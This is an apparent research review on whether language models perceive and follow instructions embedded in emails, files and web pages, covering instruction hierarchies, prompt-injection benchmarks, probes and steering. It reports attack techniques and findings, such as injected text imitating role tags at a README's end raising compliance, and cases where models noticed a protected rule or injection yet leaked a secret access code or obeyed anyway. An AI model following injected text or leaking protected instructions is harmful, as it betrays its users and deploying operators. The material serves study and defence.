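# What Determines Whether a Language Model Follows an Instruction It Has Perceived

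## Perceiving an instruction and following it

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Companies use such models to build assistants and agents that read email, search the web, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf. An assistant receives instructions from the company that sets it up and from the user, but the material it reads often contains instructions too, such as requests for a reply in emails, commands to type in manuals, and obligations in contracts. An instruction inside material that the model received to process, such as a web page, an email or a document, is an *embedded instruction*. The model should normally treat it as information, but sometimes carries it out, either because it never registered whose instruction it was or because it registered this and acted anyway.

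Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a new email. The sender works for another company and wants to know when the user's next product will come out. The assistant may report the question in its summary, but it has no business answering it. Four outcomes are possible:

- Perceived and followed: the assistant registers that the email contains a request, perhaps even writes that the user never asked for a reply, and sends the date anyway.
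- Perceived and not followed: the assistant registers the request and sends nothing.
- Not perceived: the assistant sends nothing, and no test of the model turns up any sign that it registered the request.
- Followed without any sign of recognition: the assistant sends the date as if the user had asked for it, and nothing it writes marks the request as the sender's.

Here, perceiving an instruction means registering it in a way that a test can detect, whether in the model's answer to a direct question, its written reasoning, or its internal activations. The user in the example sees only whether a date went out.

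The fourth outcome is a little odd. The model must have processed the words of the request to act on them, but it may not have registered who was asking. A model could recognize that a sentence asks for something without recognizing that the asker is a stranger.

### One stream of tokens

A model reads its input as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The company's instructions, the user's question, the email and the model's own earlier reasoning all go into the same sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) points out that the same layers of the network process all of it, so the architecture does not strictly separate instructions from data.

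No barrier separates the text a model receives from different sources, but *role tags* label it. These special tokens mark a stretch of text as coming from a particular source, or *role*. In the format that OpenAI documents in its openai-harmony package, for instance, each message opens with a special token and the name of the role, further tokens mark where the text begins and ends, and the model writes its reasoning and its reply to separate channels. The usual roles are system (the company that built the application), user, tool (search results, files, emails and other outside content), the model's own reasoning, and its reply. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what the tags should convey: a user tag marks outside text that needs a response and may be hostile, a reasoning tag marks the model's own thinking, which it can trust and act on,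 and a tool tag marks content to use but never to obey.

But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the rest of the text, and a model must learn in training how to interpret them, which it may do imperfectly. A text's *perceived source* is the role that the model internally treats it as coming from, and this can differ from the role tag.

Tags alone do not determine which instruction a model follows when two sources conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed a rule for such conflicts in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argued that models often gave a developer's system message the same priority as text from users and strangers. Under their *instruction hierarchy*, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool outputs. A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is *aligned* with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car sales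 assistant should switch to Spanish when a customer asks. If the instruction is *misaligned*, because it opposes the assistant's task or is unrelated to it, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

To teach this, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of synthetic examples. For aligned instructions, they split a compound request into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. This is a sensible defence, but it complicates the study of perception, because when the training works, a model that registered the instruction and set it aside produces the same output as one that never registered it.

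Others have since adapted the idea. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the three trained levels to five. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, ranks Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and the users in rough order of trust, but adds that this is not a strict hierarchy. Emails, documents and search results are outside this ranking. It says Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email containing instructions, and Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not follow them directly. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to perceive the instructions without following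 them, whereas a model trained to answer as if the instructions were absent could meet Wallace and colleagues' standard without perceiving them.

*Prompt injection* is an attack on this arrangement in which someone without authority writes text for the model to obey. In *direct* injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In *indirect* injection, the text arrives through outside content, such as a web page containing an instruction for a visiting agent to forward its user's mail. The product enquiry above is not an attack, but it reaches the model by the same route, and the same four outcomes apply. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of injection attempts after which the model does what the injected text instructs. This rate doesn't distinguish instructions the model resisted from those it missed.

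### When an email is a request and when it is data

The instructions in a text cannot be marked once and for all, because whether a passage is an instruction can depend on what the user has asked for. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives an example. An assistant's system prompt forbids it to share project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user says "summarise my new emails", the email is data, and the assistant reports the question in it. If the user says "respond to my new emails", the same email carries a request to act on, because the user has asked the assistant to deal with what the sender wants.

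Kariyappa and Suh write this as two functions of a message m and its context C. The instruction component, ψ_I(m, C), is the behaviour the message calls for, and the data component, ψ_D(m, C), is the content to process without acting on it. Either can change with C even when m stays the same. The model should follow the *active instructions*, which are the non-empty instruction components that don't conflict with an instruction of higher privilege. In the summary case, the email contributes no active instructions. In the reply case, its instruction component is "tell the sender the release date", which conflicts with the system rule, so the assistant should write back without giving the date.

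So acting on an embedded instruction is not always a mistake. An agent that never did anything an email asked for would be useless at answering email, and Wallace and colleagues warned that a flat refusal to follow lower-ranked text would badly damage a model's ability to follow instructions. (For web browsing and tool use they nonetheless assumed, in that first version, that every embedded instruction was misaligned.)

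"Not followed" is also ambiguous. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between processing an embedded instruction as data and ignoring it. A translator has to translate the instruction along with the rest of the text, while a summariser can mention it or leave it out, depending on what the summary is for. The paper's benchmark uses inserted sentences that make the difference visible in the output. For example, the task might be to list all the universities in a document that contains a stray question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has executed the question, one that adds Stanford to its list has processed the question as data, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it. A single output can also both answer the question and list Stanford.

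This improves on counting hijacks, but it still measures behaviour. A model might leave Stanford off the list because it registered the question and treated it as text that didn't belong, or because it never registered the question. Ye and colleagues raise the same difficulty about experiments that move an instruction from one role to another. If the output stays the same, the model may have mistaken the role, or perceived it correctly and disregarded the hierarchy. Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence other than the output.

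### Evidence that a model perceived an instruction

The simplest way to find out whether a model has perceived an instruction is to ask it. Kariyappa and Suh add a message at the end of the conversation that tells the model to ignore the user's task and say only whether the latest user message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. In a second version, they show the model its own response and ask whether that response broke a rule. Direct questions are easy to ask, and they work on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But the question points the model to something it might have overlooked, so a correct answer shows that the model can find the conflict when asked to look, not that it had found the conflict while doing the task. The wording of the question also matters. When the user wants a summary of an email, "Does this email contain a request?" and "Does this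 email contain an instruction for you?" have different right answers.

The *reasoning trace*, the written reasoning that many current models produce before an answer, comes from the run in question, so it avoids the first problem. If the model writes in its trace that the email asks for something the user did not, it registered the request during the task. A trace without such a remark is much harder to interpret, because a model can use information that it never writes down. Kariyappa and Suh therefore treat traces as diagnostic evidence and not as an infallible record of the model's computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that traces can leave out what influenced the answer even when a model needs written reasoning to do the task, although the experiments covered only benign behaviours in models of up to 31 billion parameters.

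A *linear probe* uses a model's internal activations, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. As the model processes text, each layer holds a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations or hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total into a probability that some property is present. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, for example, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) probe the hidden state just before the agent starts to write. They label an example positive if the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent goes on to follow it, so the probe looks for exposure separately from compliance.

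Probes can also target the perceived source of a text. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn the style and ignore the tag. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues take neutral passages of web text and wrap each one in all five role tags in turn. Because the content is the same for every role, the probe can learn only from the effect of the tags. Applied to new text, it gives a probability for each role at each token, which indicates, for example, how strongly the model represents a line of an email as coming from the user.

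A successful probe shows that a property can be predicted from information in the model's activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information or what the information is. Gupta and Tembey warn that a probe trained to separate clean inputs from injected ones may respond to typical attack wording, or to instruction-like text in general, and they cite work in which probes had responded to a text's length, position or source dataset. They treat the presence of an injection, the model's recognition of it and the success of the attack as distinct events, which seems the right default. Probes also require access to activations, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

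Dong and colleagues compared the probe with the trace, and three of the four outcomes seem to appear in their data. They examined 634 turns in which the probe had correctly detected an injection. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, working on the hardest settings of a simulated banking and travel benchmark. A second model judged the agent's reasoning and action at each turn. In 47.0% of the turns, the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not defend itself successfully. In 30.9%, it never considered the risk in its reasoning. In the remaining 22.1%, it made an explicit defensive judgement and acted safely.

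The 22.1% are clear cases of perceived and not followed, and many of the 47.0% look like perceived and followed. The 30.9% are less certain because their label describes the agent's reasoning, not its action. It covers turns in which the agent obeyed without comment, but possibly also turns in which it did nothing wrong. Among turns from runs where the attack eventually failed, fewer than half carried the label for an explicit defence. "Not perceived" is missing by design, since the probe had flagged every turn. The percentages come from one small model under difficult conditions and should not be taken as typical of other models or conditions. They do show that an agent can recognise an attack in its reasoning trace and still fail to act on that recognition, and that this happened often.

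### Intervening on activations

Researchers can use questions, traces and probes to observe a model. To find out whether an internal state affects what the model does, they have to change that state and see what happens.

In *steering*, researchers change a model's activations while it processes a text. A common method is to average the activations over examples that have some property and subtract the average over examples that lack it. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers add a multiple of it to the activations on a new text. If pushing an email's activations towards "this comes from the user" makes the model more likely to do what the email asks, then the direction influences compliance, which a probe could not have shown. Researchers need to watch the size of the push, because a large enough one will disrupt almost any behaviour. The direction may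 also carry other properties along with the intended one.

*Patching* replaces a model's hidden state with one from elsewhere. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) average the hidden state at a given layer and at the last token of the prompt, over runs in which the model resisted an injection. They then overwrite the state at the same point in a complying run with this average, let the model continue writing, and record whether it now resists. Repeating this at every layer shows where a change of state can reverse the behaviour. Because any large disruption might stop a model from complying, they also patch in states from harmless prompts, states from other complying runs, and random noise of the same size. A resistant state has to do clearly better than these controls. They also compare runs on identical prompts that sometimes produce compliance and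 sometimes resistance, which rules out differences in the text as the explanation. A successful patch identifies a point that the signal passes through, but the model may have computed the signal earlier.

### What might decide between the outcomes

Several features of an instruction could plausibly determine whether a model follows it. One is its position, including how near it is to the start or end of the context and how far it is from a conflicting instruction. Its official label and its perceived source are separate features, because an attacker who controls a web page cannot change the page's official label but can write in the voice of a user. Visibility, meaning how plainly the instruction stands out from the surrounding text, could also matter, as could wording, which ranges from a passing question to an order that claims special authority. Hermon and colleagues vary both placement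 and framing in their benchmark. The last feature is how well the instruction fits the task. A request to write a summary in French departs much less from the task than a request to abandon the summary. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) names both the form of an embedded instruction and its conflict with the task as influences on compliance.

Each of these could affect whether the model perceives an instruction or whether it follows one it has perceived. For example, moving a request from the first line of an email to the middle of a long paragraph might stop the model from perceiving it, or the model might perceive it fully but give it less weight in what it does next. Compliance would fall in both cases, and only a separate measurement of perception could tell them apart.

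## How detection holds while obedience falls in long conversations

Distance is one of the easier features to test because researchers can leave two conflicting instructions unchanged and add more conversation between them. Kariyappa and Suh did this with three reasoning models and used the models' reasoning traces to find where each failure began. In a separate test, one model's obedience to its system prompt fell to zero as the conversation grew, but it still detected the conflict almost every time they asked it to check for one.

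### From the context to a compliant answer

Kariyappa and Suh rank messages as Wallace and colleagues do, but place earlier conversation history between user messages and tool results. They collect every non-empty instruction component in the context C into a set:

I(C) = { ψ_I(m, C) : m ∈ C and ψ_I(m, C) ≠ ∅ }

Removing every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one leaves the active instructions, or *active set*, A(C):

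A(C) = I(C) \ { i ∈ I(C) : some j ∈ I(C) outranks i and conflicts with i }

Two instructions conflict if following one would violate a constraint that the other imposes. These constraints include the implicit one that a model should stay within what higher-ranked parties have authorised. A command on a web page to forward the user's mail therefore conflicts with the user's request for a summary, even if nobody has forbidden forwarding mail.

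If the system prompt says to answer only in English and the user asks for French, I(C) contains both instructions, but A(C) contains only the English rule because it outranks the user's request. If two sentences of the same system prompt contradict each other, neither outranks the other, so both stay in A(C) and no answer can satisfy both.

To comply, a model must find the relevant instructions (*instruction identification*), work out which are active (*conflict resolution*), and write an answer that follows the active ones (*response realization*). Kariyappa and Suh assign each non-compliant answer to the earliest stage that failed.

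If the model in the example answers in French and plans a translation in its trace without mentioning the English rule, identification failed. If it mentions the rule but concludes that the user's request should take priority because it is more recent, conflict resolution failed. Kariyappa and Suh describe a real case in which realization failed. A system prompt contained a made-up access code and an instruction never to include it in a response. When the user asked for pseudocode describing the system instructions, the model noted in its trace that the access code must not appear, then wrote pseudocode that included it.

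That case is a clear example of perceived and followed, since the model wrote down the rule and still did what the user asked. A conflict-resolution failure usually also shows that the model perceived both instructions but ranked them wrongly. Identification failures, in which the trace omits or misstates an active instruction, are harder to interpret because the model may still have represented the instruction without writing it down.

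Their scoring also broadens the identification category slightly. By their definition, a trace that mentions both instructions but not the conflict between them is a resolution failure, yet their counting procedure classifies it as an identification failure. The model may therefore have registered both instructions in some of the cases counted as identification failures.

### Which stage fails as conversations grow

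Kariyappa and Suh adapted IHEval, an existing benchmark of conflicting instructions in which a program checks the answers. Each conversation opens with a system instruction and ends with a user message that contradicts it. They inserted 0, 4 or 8 harmless turns between the two, each consisting of a user message and a reply from a public chat dataset. At each length, they tested 541 rule-following items, with rules on matters such as letter case, bullet counts and forbidden words, and 1,860 safety items, in which the user tries to extract the system prompt or override a rule that protects a secret.

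Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered every item once. A judge model discarded failures caused by checker errors, then read the traces and classified the remaining failures.

On the rule-following items, failures generally became more common as more turns were inserted, and the mix of failure types changed. With no inserted turns, most of Qwen's failures were in conflict resolution. As the conversation grew, identification failures became the main type, with Qwen's traces increasingly omitting the system rule. Gemma's failures shifted in the same direction, although it failed much less often overall.

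The results were different for the safety items. Gemma complied at a high rate at every conversation length. Qwen failed more often, mainly at conflict resolution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed modestly more often as the conversation grew, and most of its failures were realization failures like the pseudocode case. One possible reason for the contrast is that a request to reveal a secret refers to what the system prompt protects, which may help a model retrieve the rule from far back in the conversation more than a request for a different output format does.

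So the diagnosis from the three-stage account varies with the model, the task and the failures researchers analyze. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, applied the account to nine models and found that realization was the largest failure category in eight of them, with shares from 69.1% to 98.2%. In the ninth, Gemma4-12B-it, 53.9% of failures were at identification.

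The system message and the user message each asked for a mechanical operation on the other's text, such as reversing every character. The classification covered only answers that matched neither requested result, so it excluded answers that correctly carried out the user's operation. "Realization failure" here often meant that the model chose the right task and made a mistake in it. The result is therefore not strong evidence that models know the right instruction and follow the wrong one.

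### Obedience falls to zero and detection does not

Kariyappa and Suh found the sharpest separation between detection and obedience in a simpler test, which they ran only on Gemma-4-31B-IT. The system prompt was an ordinary list of rules about accuracy, privacy and unsafe requests, with a line near the end telling the model to respond only in English. After the harmless turns, the user asked the model to rewrite its previous response in French. The model obeyed the English rule 61.7% of the time with one inserted turn and 0.0% of the time with eight.

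They then asked Gemma their two direct questions, about the conflict and about its own answer, on the same conversations. Gemma almost always answered both correctly, at every conversation length. At eight turns, it always broke the English rule but nearly always recognised the violation when asked.

This rules out the explanation that the model could no longer access the rule. The model could still find the rule eight turns back and work out that it outranked the user's request, but failed to use it while answering.

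The detection question itself points to the conflict, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model was aware of the conflict while it wrote in French. In the ordinary run, the newest instruction is the request for French. In the detection run, it is the question about conflicts, which carries the authority of a system message. A model that simply gave great weight to the newest instruction would write French in the ordinary run and correctly report the conflict in the detection run.

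A second reason for caution is that every conversation in the language test contained a conflict and the detection prompt showed "true" as the example answer, so a model that always said yes would have scored perfectly. Results from the larger benchmark make it unlikely that Gemma did this. Asked a similar question there, it caught 99.6% of the rule-following conflicts and gave needless warnings in only 0.2% of conversations without one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less reliable. It caught 98.2% of the rule-following conflicts but gave needless warnings in 12.2% of conversations without one, and it caught only 79.3% of the conflicts on the safety items.

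A similar gap can appear without a long conversation. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing personas in one system prompt, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. The personas had equal authority, so the active set cannot settle the conflict. When asked whether the two personas were compatible, the models raised a conflict in 96% of responses, calling the personas incompatible in 33% and mentioning a tension in another 63%. Half of the answers to ordinary requests, such as whether to bet a day's income on the horses, mentioned no tension. The models took one side in 45% of responses under the two-persona prompts.

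Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' silence about the conflict doesn't come purely from an inability to recognise it, which seems right. But they measured what the answers disclosed, and a model could notice the conflict and reasonably not mention it to a user who asked only about a bet. Their result is better evidence that answers can fail to reveal a conflict than that models perceive it at the time.

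For long conversations, the traces help to choose between the readings. On the rule-following items, the category that grew was traces that omitted the system rule. This suggests that, as distance grows, models often fail to retrieve a rule they could find if prompted, which is closer to "followed without any sign of recognition" than to "perceived and followed". Kariyappa and Suh report no trace diagnosis for the language test itself, so applying this explanation there is an inference from a related experiment.

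The study also tested two ways of using detection to correct answers. In one, a second thread of the same model checks the conversation for conflicts while the main thread answers. If the second thread finds a conflict, the system discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. In the other, the model reviews its own draft and rewrites it if it breaks a rule. Reviewing drafts worked best on the rule-following items, cutting failures by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3.

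Even a fixed reminder to follow the hierarchy, which did not name the conflict, cut these failures sharply. We would expect this if the models mostly needed a prompt to check for conflicts. But each warning is also a new system message close to the answer, so it shortens the distance between system instructions and the answer as well as flagging the conflict.

The monitors helped less against an attacker that revised its message after each failure. The check for conflicts reduced successful attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the check had fired, so the model had detected the conflict, received a warning about it, and broken the protected rule anyway. This is the most direct evidence in Kariyappa and Suh's work that detection can fail to produce obedience.

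### Distance, order and channel

As Kariyappa and Suh added turns, they kept the system instruction first, the conflicting request last, and the role tags on both. The added turns therefore increased the system instruction's distance from the request and from the answer by the same amount, so the experiment cannot show which distance matters. They also made the context longer.

The content of the intervening turns matters too. *IHDec* (2026) reports that obedience to system instructions falls from single-turn to multi-turn conversations, and most severely when user messages contradict the system prompt twice. The paper's explanation is that the dialogue history already follows the user's preferred format, which reinforces the pattern. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) compares two-turn conversations that have a conflict only in the first turn with ones that have the same conflict in both. Models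 recovered more often from a single conflict, but when the conflict persisted, accuracy under default prompts fell below 0.15 for most baseline methods. The effect of repeated conflict can therefore be mistaken for an effect of distance, a problem Kariyappa and Suh avoid by using harmless turns.

The position of an embedded instruction can mean how far it is from the model's next action, what the model has read before it, or the channel through which it arrives, and these are easy to confuse.

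*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools, with an injected instruction placed in one of the first five tool results. With GPT-4o-mini and 20 scenarios, the attack success rate was 60%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0% for the first through fifth positions. Later injections failed mostly because the agents never saw them, rather than because the agents resisted them better. Each task was built around three tool calls, and agents often finished sooner. With the injection in the second result, 13 of the 20 runs ended before the agent reached it.

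Among the runs that reached the injected text, the agent followed it in 12 of 18 when it appeared at the first tool call, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Two more successes at the third call would have matched the second, so the decline could easily be chance. Rashidi suggests that harmless results build up a context that makes a later injection look irrelevant, but notes that tasks reaching a third call may differ in other ways. He also lists recency as a possible explanation. This seems less plausible, because a new tool result is normally the latest text in the context when the agent chooses its next step. His design instead varies how much the agent has read beforehand.

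*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner test of order, because it counts only injections that the agent retrieved and keeps their wording identical. The researchers rewrote the user's request for one office task so that GPT-5.4 would read the task's four applications in each of the 24 possible orders, for 1,440 runs in all. The injection succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the application containing it first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% of the time when the agent read that application second, third and fourth. Order made little difference here, and the confidence intervals overlap, but a modest effect would be hard to see at such low rates.

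Within a single text, injections often succeed more when they appear late. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed 51.2% of injections at the end of a text and 39.5% at the start, though for GPT-5.4 on coding tasks the rates were almost equal (13.0% and 12.6%). In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, success in a code-review task rose from 0.53 with the injection in the first line to 0.87 with it in the last. *ToolHazard* (2026) shows why position within a text should be distinguished from the step at which an agent meets the injection. Injections succeeded more often at earlier steps, but also in later fields of a single tool response.

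Planted text is not always most effective at the end of the input. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that it worked 6% of the time on Kimi-K2.6 when placed before a document and 61% of the time when placed a quarter of the way in. The test used a specific defence and an attack adapted to it, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) reversed the effect of an instruction's position by changing the format of the text. They planted an instruction in a project's README file, which usually explains what the project does, and measured how often an agent running gpt-oss-120b complied when it opened the file. Compliance with a plain instruction fell from 8% at the beginning of the file to 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. When the text imitated the model's role tags, compliance rose from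 6% at the beginning to 7% in the middle and 20% at the end.

Day and colleagues suggest that by the end of a file the model is already reading it as documentation, so a plain command there looks like more description. The imitation tags interrupt that reading, and in its traces the model called the text system instructions. If this is right, an instruction's position matters partly because it affects where the model thinks the instruction came from. The start of the whole context may have its own effect for the same reason, since models tend to represent early text as system text.

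Studies that compare channels often change the text's position too. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models produce industrial paperwork such as safety summaries and customs forms. Malicious text succeeded 57.0% of the time when hidden in the source document and 73.2% of the time when appended to the prompt. But the hidden text was placed at a random point in the document, while the appended text always came last, so the 16-point gap could reflect the channel, the position or both. The channels also differ in authority, because a model is often supposed to obey text in its user's prompt.

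Guo and colleagues' coding experiment shows a channel effect that recency cannot explain. Their table below gives the percentage of retrieved injections that GPT-5.4 carried out, for two of the seven instructions they tested.

| Where the instruction stood | Secretly list all files | Copy the system's account file |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's request | 100 | 100 |
| Description of a tool | 100 | 100 |
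| README file | 86 | 17 |
| TODO file | 61 | 0 |
| Data file | 30 | 5 |
| Code file | 19 | 2 |

The user's request and the tool descriptions had the strongest effect, even though they normally reach an agent before any file and are therefore further from its later actions. The differences among the files are more puzzling, because the agent receives all of them as tool results, with the same official label. GPT-5.4 may have given README and TODO files more authority because they commonly contain instructions for people. But the user also told the agent to look through the project's documentation before starting, which could have made instructions there seem relevant to the task.

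Relevance confounds the results on page location even more. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) put injections in different parts of a copy of LinkedIn while agents assessed a job candidate. Injections in the candidate's "About" section succeeded 52% to 59% of the time, against 1% to 4% for a random post in the feed. The task sent the agent to the candidate's profile, and the higher figure comes from a version that named the "About" section. An agent doing this task has much more reason to read that section closely than a stranger's post, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of location from the effect of relevance to the task.

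Retrieving a text also does not guarantee that the model perceived the instruction in it. In Guo and colleagues' tool-use tests, GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of the retrieved injections that failed against it and explicitly refused only 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% and explicitly refused 33.2%. The ignored injections could include some that the agent missed and some that it noticed but did not follow. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 followed almost none of the same injections.

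## How much the official label counts when system prompt and user disagree

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the official label by itself. It presents eight open models with the same two conflicting instructions twice, once under different role tags and once under the same tag.

They wrote 41 pairs of constraints that no single answer can satisfy, such as responding in JSON (a data format) or in plain English, and opening with "Hello" or with "Greetings". A program checks which constraint an answer meets. Each pair appears in four conditions:

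- A: the system prompt contains one constraint, and the user message contains only a task.
- B: the user message contains one constraint and the task, and there is no system prompt.
- C: the system prompt contains one constraint, and the user message contains the opposite one and the task.
- D: the user message contains both constraints and the task.

Every pair of instructions is tested in both directions, with the system and user instructions swapped, so that a model's general preference for plain English isn't mistaken for a tendency to follow the system prompt. Condition C also combines five wordings of the system instruction with five of the user's.

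### The System Authority Delta

The *system compliance rate*, SCR_C, is the share of answers in condition C that meet the system prompt's constraint and not the user's. D_first is the share of answers in condition D that meet the constraint placed first, which is the one the system prompt contained in condition C. The *System Authority Delta* is the difference between them, using only the plainest wording:

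SAD = SCR_C − D_first

Suppose a model follows the system prompt in 60 of 100 conflicts. When both constraints are in the user message, it follows the first one in 40 of 100. Its delta is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, so moving the first constraint into the system prompt raised compliance by 20 percentage points. If the second figure were 75, the delta would be −0.15. The model would still follow the system prompt in most conflicts, but less often than it follows the same constraint in the user message.

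The table gives the real deltas, along with how often each model's answers in condition C commented on the conflict.

| Model | System Authority Delta | Answers that mention the conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3 |
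| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9 |

In conditions A and B, where nothing opposed the constraints, every model met them at least 94% of the time. In condition C, where the user asked for the opposite, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. Inability doesn't explain Llama-3.1-8B's low compliance, because it met the constraints when the system prompt contained them and the user didn't contradict it. Conditions A and B don't show whether the model recognized that the two instructions conflicted, or that the system prompt should prevail.

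The negative deltas are more surprising. A model that ignored role tags should score about zero. Gemma-3-27B is a rough check on this, because its format has no separate system role and puts the system text in the user's turn, and its delta was +0.02. The two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B did respond to the change of channel, but in the wrong direction. They may treat a system prompt as background and a user message as the request to answer. Moving from D to C also puts the second constraint in a separate message, which might give it extra weight.

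A large positive delta doesn't guarantee that a model will keep following its system prompt either. Gemma-4-31B has the largest delta, but it stopped obeying its English-only rule after eight harmless turns in Kariyappa and Suh's language test. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested only single exchanges.

The right-hand column suggests that mentioning a conflict has little to do with resolving it correctly. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the conflict in about a third of its answers and gained nothing from the system label, while gpt-oss-20b almost never mentioned it and gained 20 points. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B received five incompatible instructions about how to retrain a model, from an operator policy, a repository's configuration, the current user, a saved note and a tool result. It listed all five with their sources, including the operator's policy, but then applied the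 wrong rule, choosing the user's because it was "the most immediate and explicit instruction".

### Reading the winner from the activations, and changing it

Llama-3.1-8B nearly always followed the user, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues used it to test whether a model's activations can predict the outcome of a conflict. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The best probe predicted whether the system prompt or the user would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each outcome, so guessing gives 0.5.

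But 0.5 is too low a baseline, because some conflicts nearly always end the same way. A classifier given only the pair of constraints, the wordings used and which constraint was in the system prompt reached 0.80, so the activations added 17 points. A better classifier of surface features might close some of that gap. The one used, as described, adds up separate contributions from each feature, so it can't represent a preference for English regardless of who asks for it, which depends on the pair and the direction together.

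The probe shows less about perception than its accuracy might suggest because, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out, a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. Ye and colleagues' role probes detect the source of a text, whereas this probe detects what the model is about to do. A model could encode that it is about to write JSON because the user asked, without encoding that the system prompt should take priority.

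The signal also seems to depend on the type of conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues repeated the probing on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b and found similar peaks of 0.95 and 0.93. When they trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another, average accuracy fell to 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B, which is chance, and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b. A general signal that the system prompt wins should have transferred better.

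They then tried to change the outcome by steering Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts, in both directions. They trained one probe for each conflict, averaged the four probe directions, and added a multiple of the average to the activations at layer 12 during generation. Compliance with the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530. These figures exclude broken text because the checker can count it as compliance. In another setting, the measured compliance rate was 0.276 even though 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops.

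Steering with each of the four directions separately gave compliance of 0.11 to 0.26, while steering with their average at the same strength gave 0.395. Averaging may help because features specific to JSON or verb tense partly cancel out, leaving more of what the conflicts share.

The result is good evidence that the model could obey the system prompt, but weaker evidence that the researchers found a "system wins" direction. Steering worked well in six of the eight cases and hardly at all in the other two. Compliance reached 0.85 when the system prompt asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, but stayed near its minimum when the requests were swapped. A direction that represented only the system prompt's authority should have worked in both cases. The verb-tense checker was also too lenient. It counted any answer without past-tense verbs as present tense, so it credited a steered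 answer written in the future tense.

### Why the most accurate direction steered poorly

The method that produced the 0.97 probe also separated the outcomes best on the four steering conflicts. But steering with the direction it found raised compliance only to 0.156 and introduced refusals and repetition.

A likely reason is that a direction can separate two groups well without accounting for much of the difference between them. The method divides the difference between the two groups' average activations by, roughly, how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, which vary independently. The first differs by 4 on average between system-following and user-following runs, with a variance of 16 within each group. The second differs by only 0.1 on average, but its variance within each group is just 0.0004. The probe then gives the first a weight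 of 4/16 = 0.25 and the second a weight of 0.1/0.0004 = 250.

This is sensible for prediction, since the second number separates the groups by five standard deviations and the first by only one, but it is a poor choice for steering. Adding the probe's direction pushes the second number far outside its normal range and changes almost nothing else. The second number may have little influence on what the model writes. The large difference between the groups in the first number might be what affects later layers, and steering barely changes that number.

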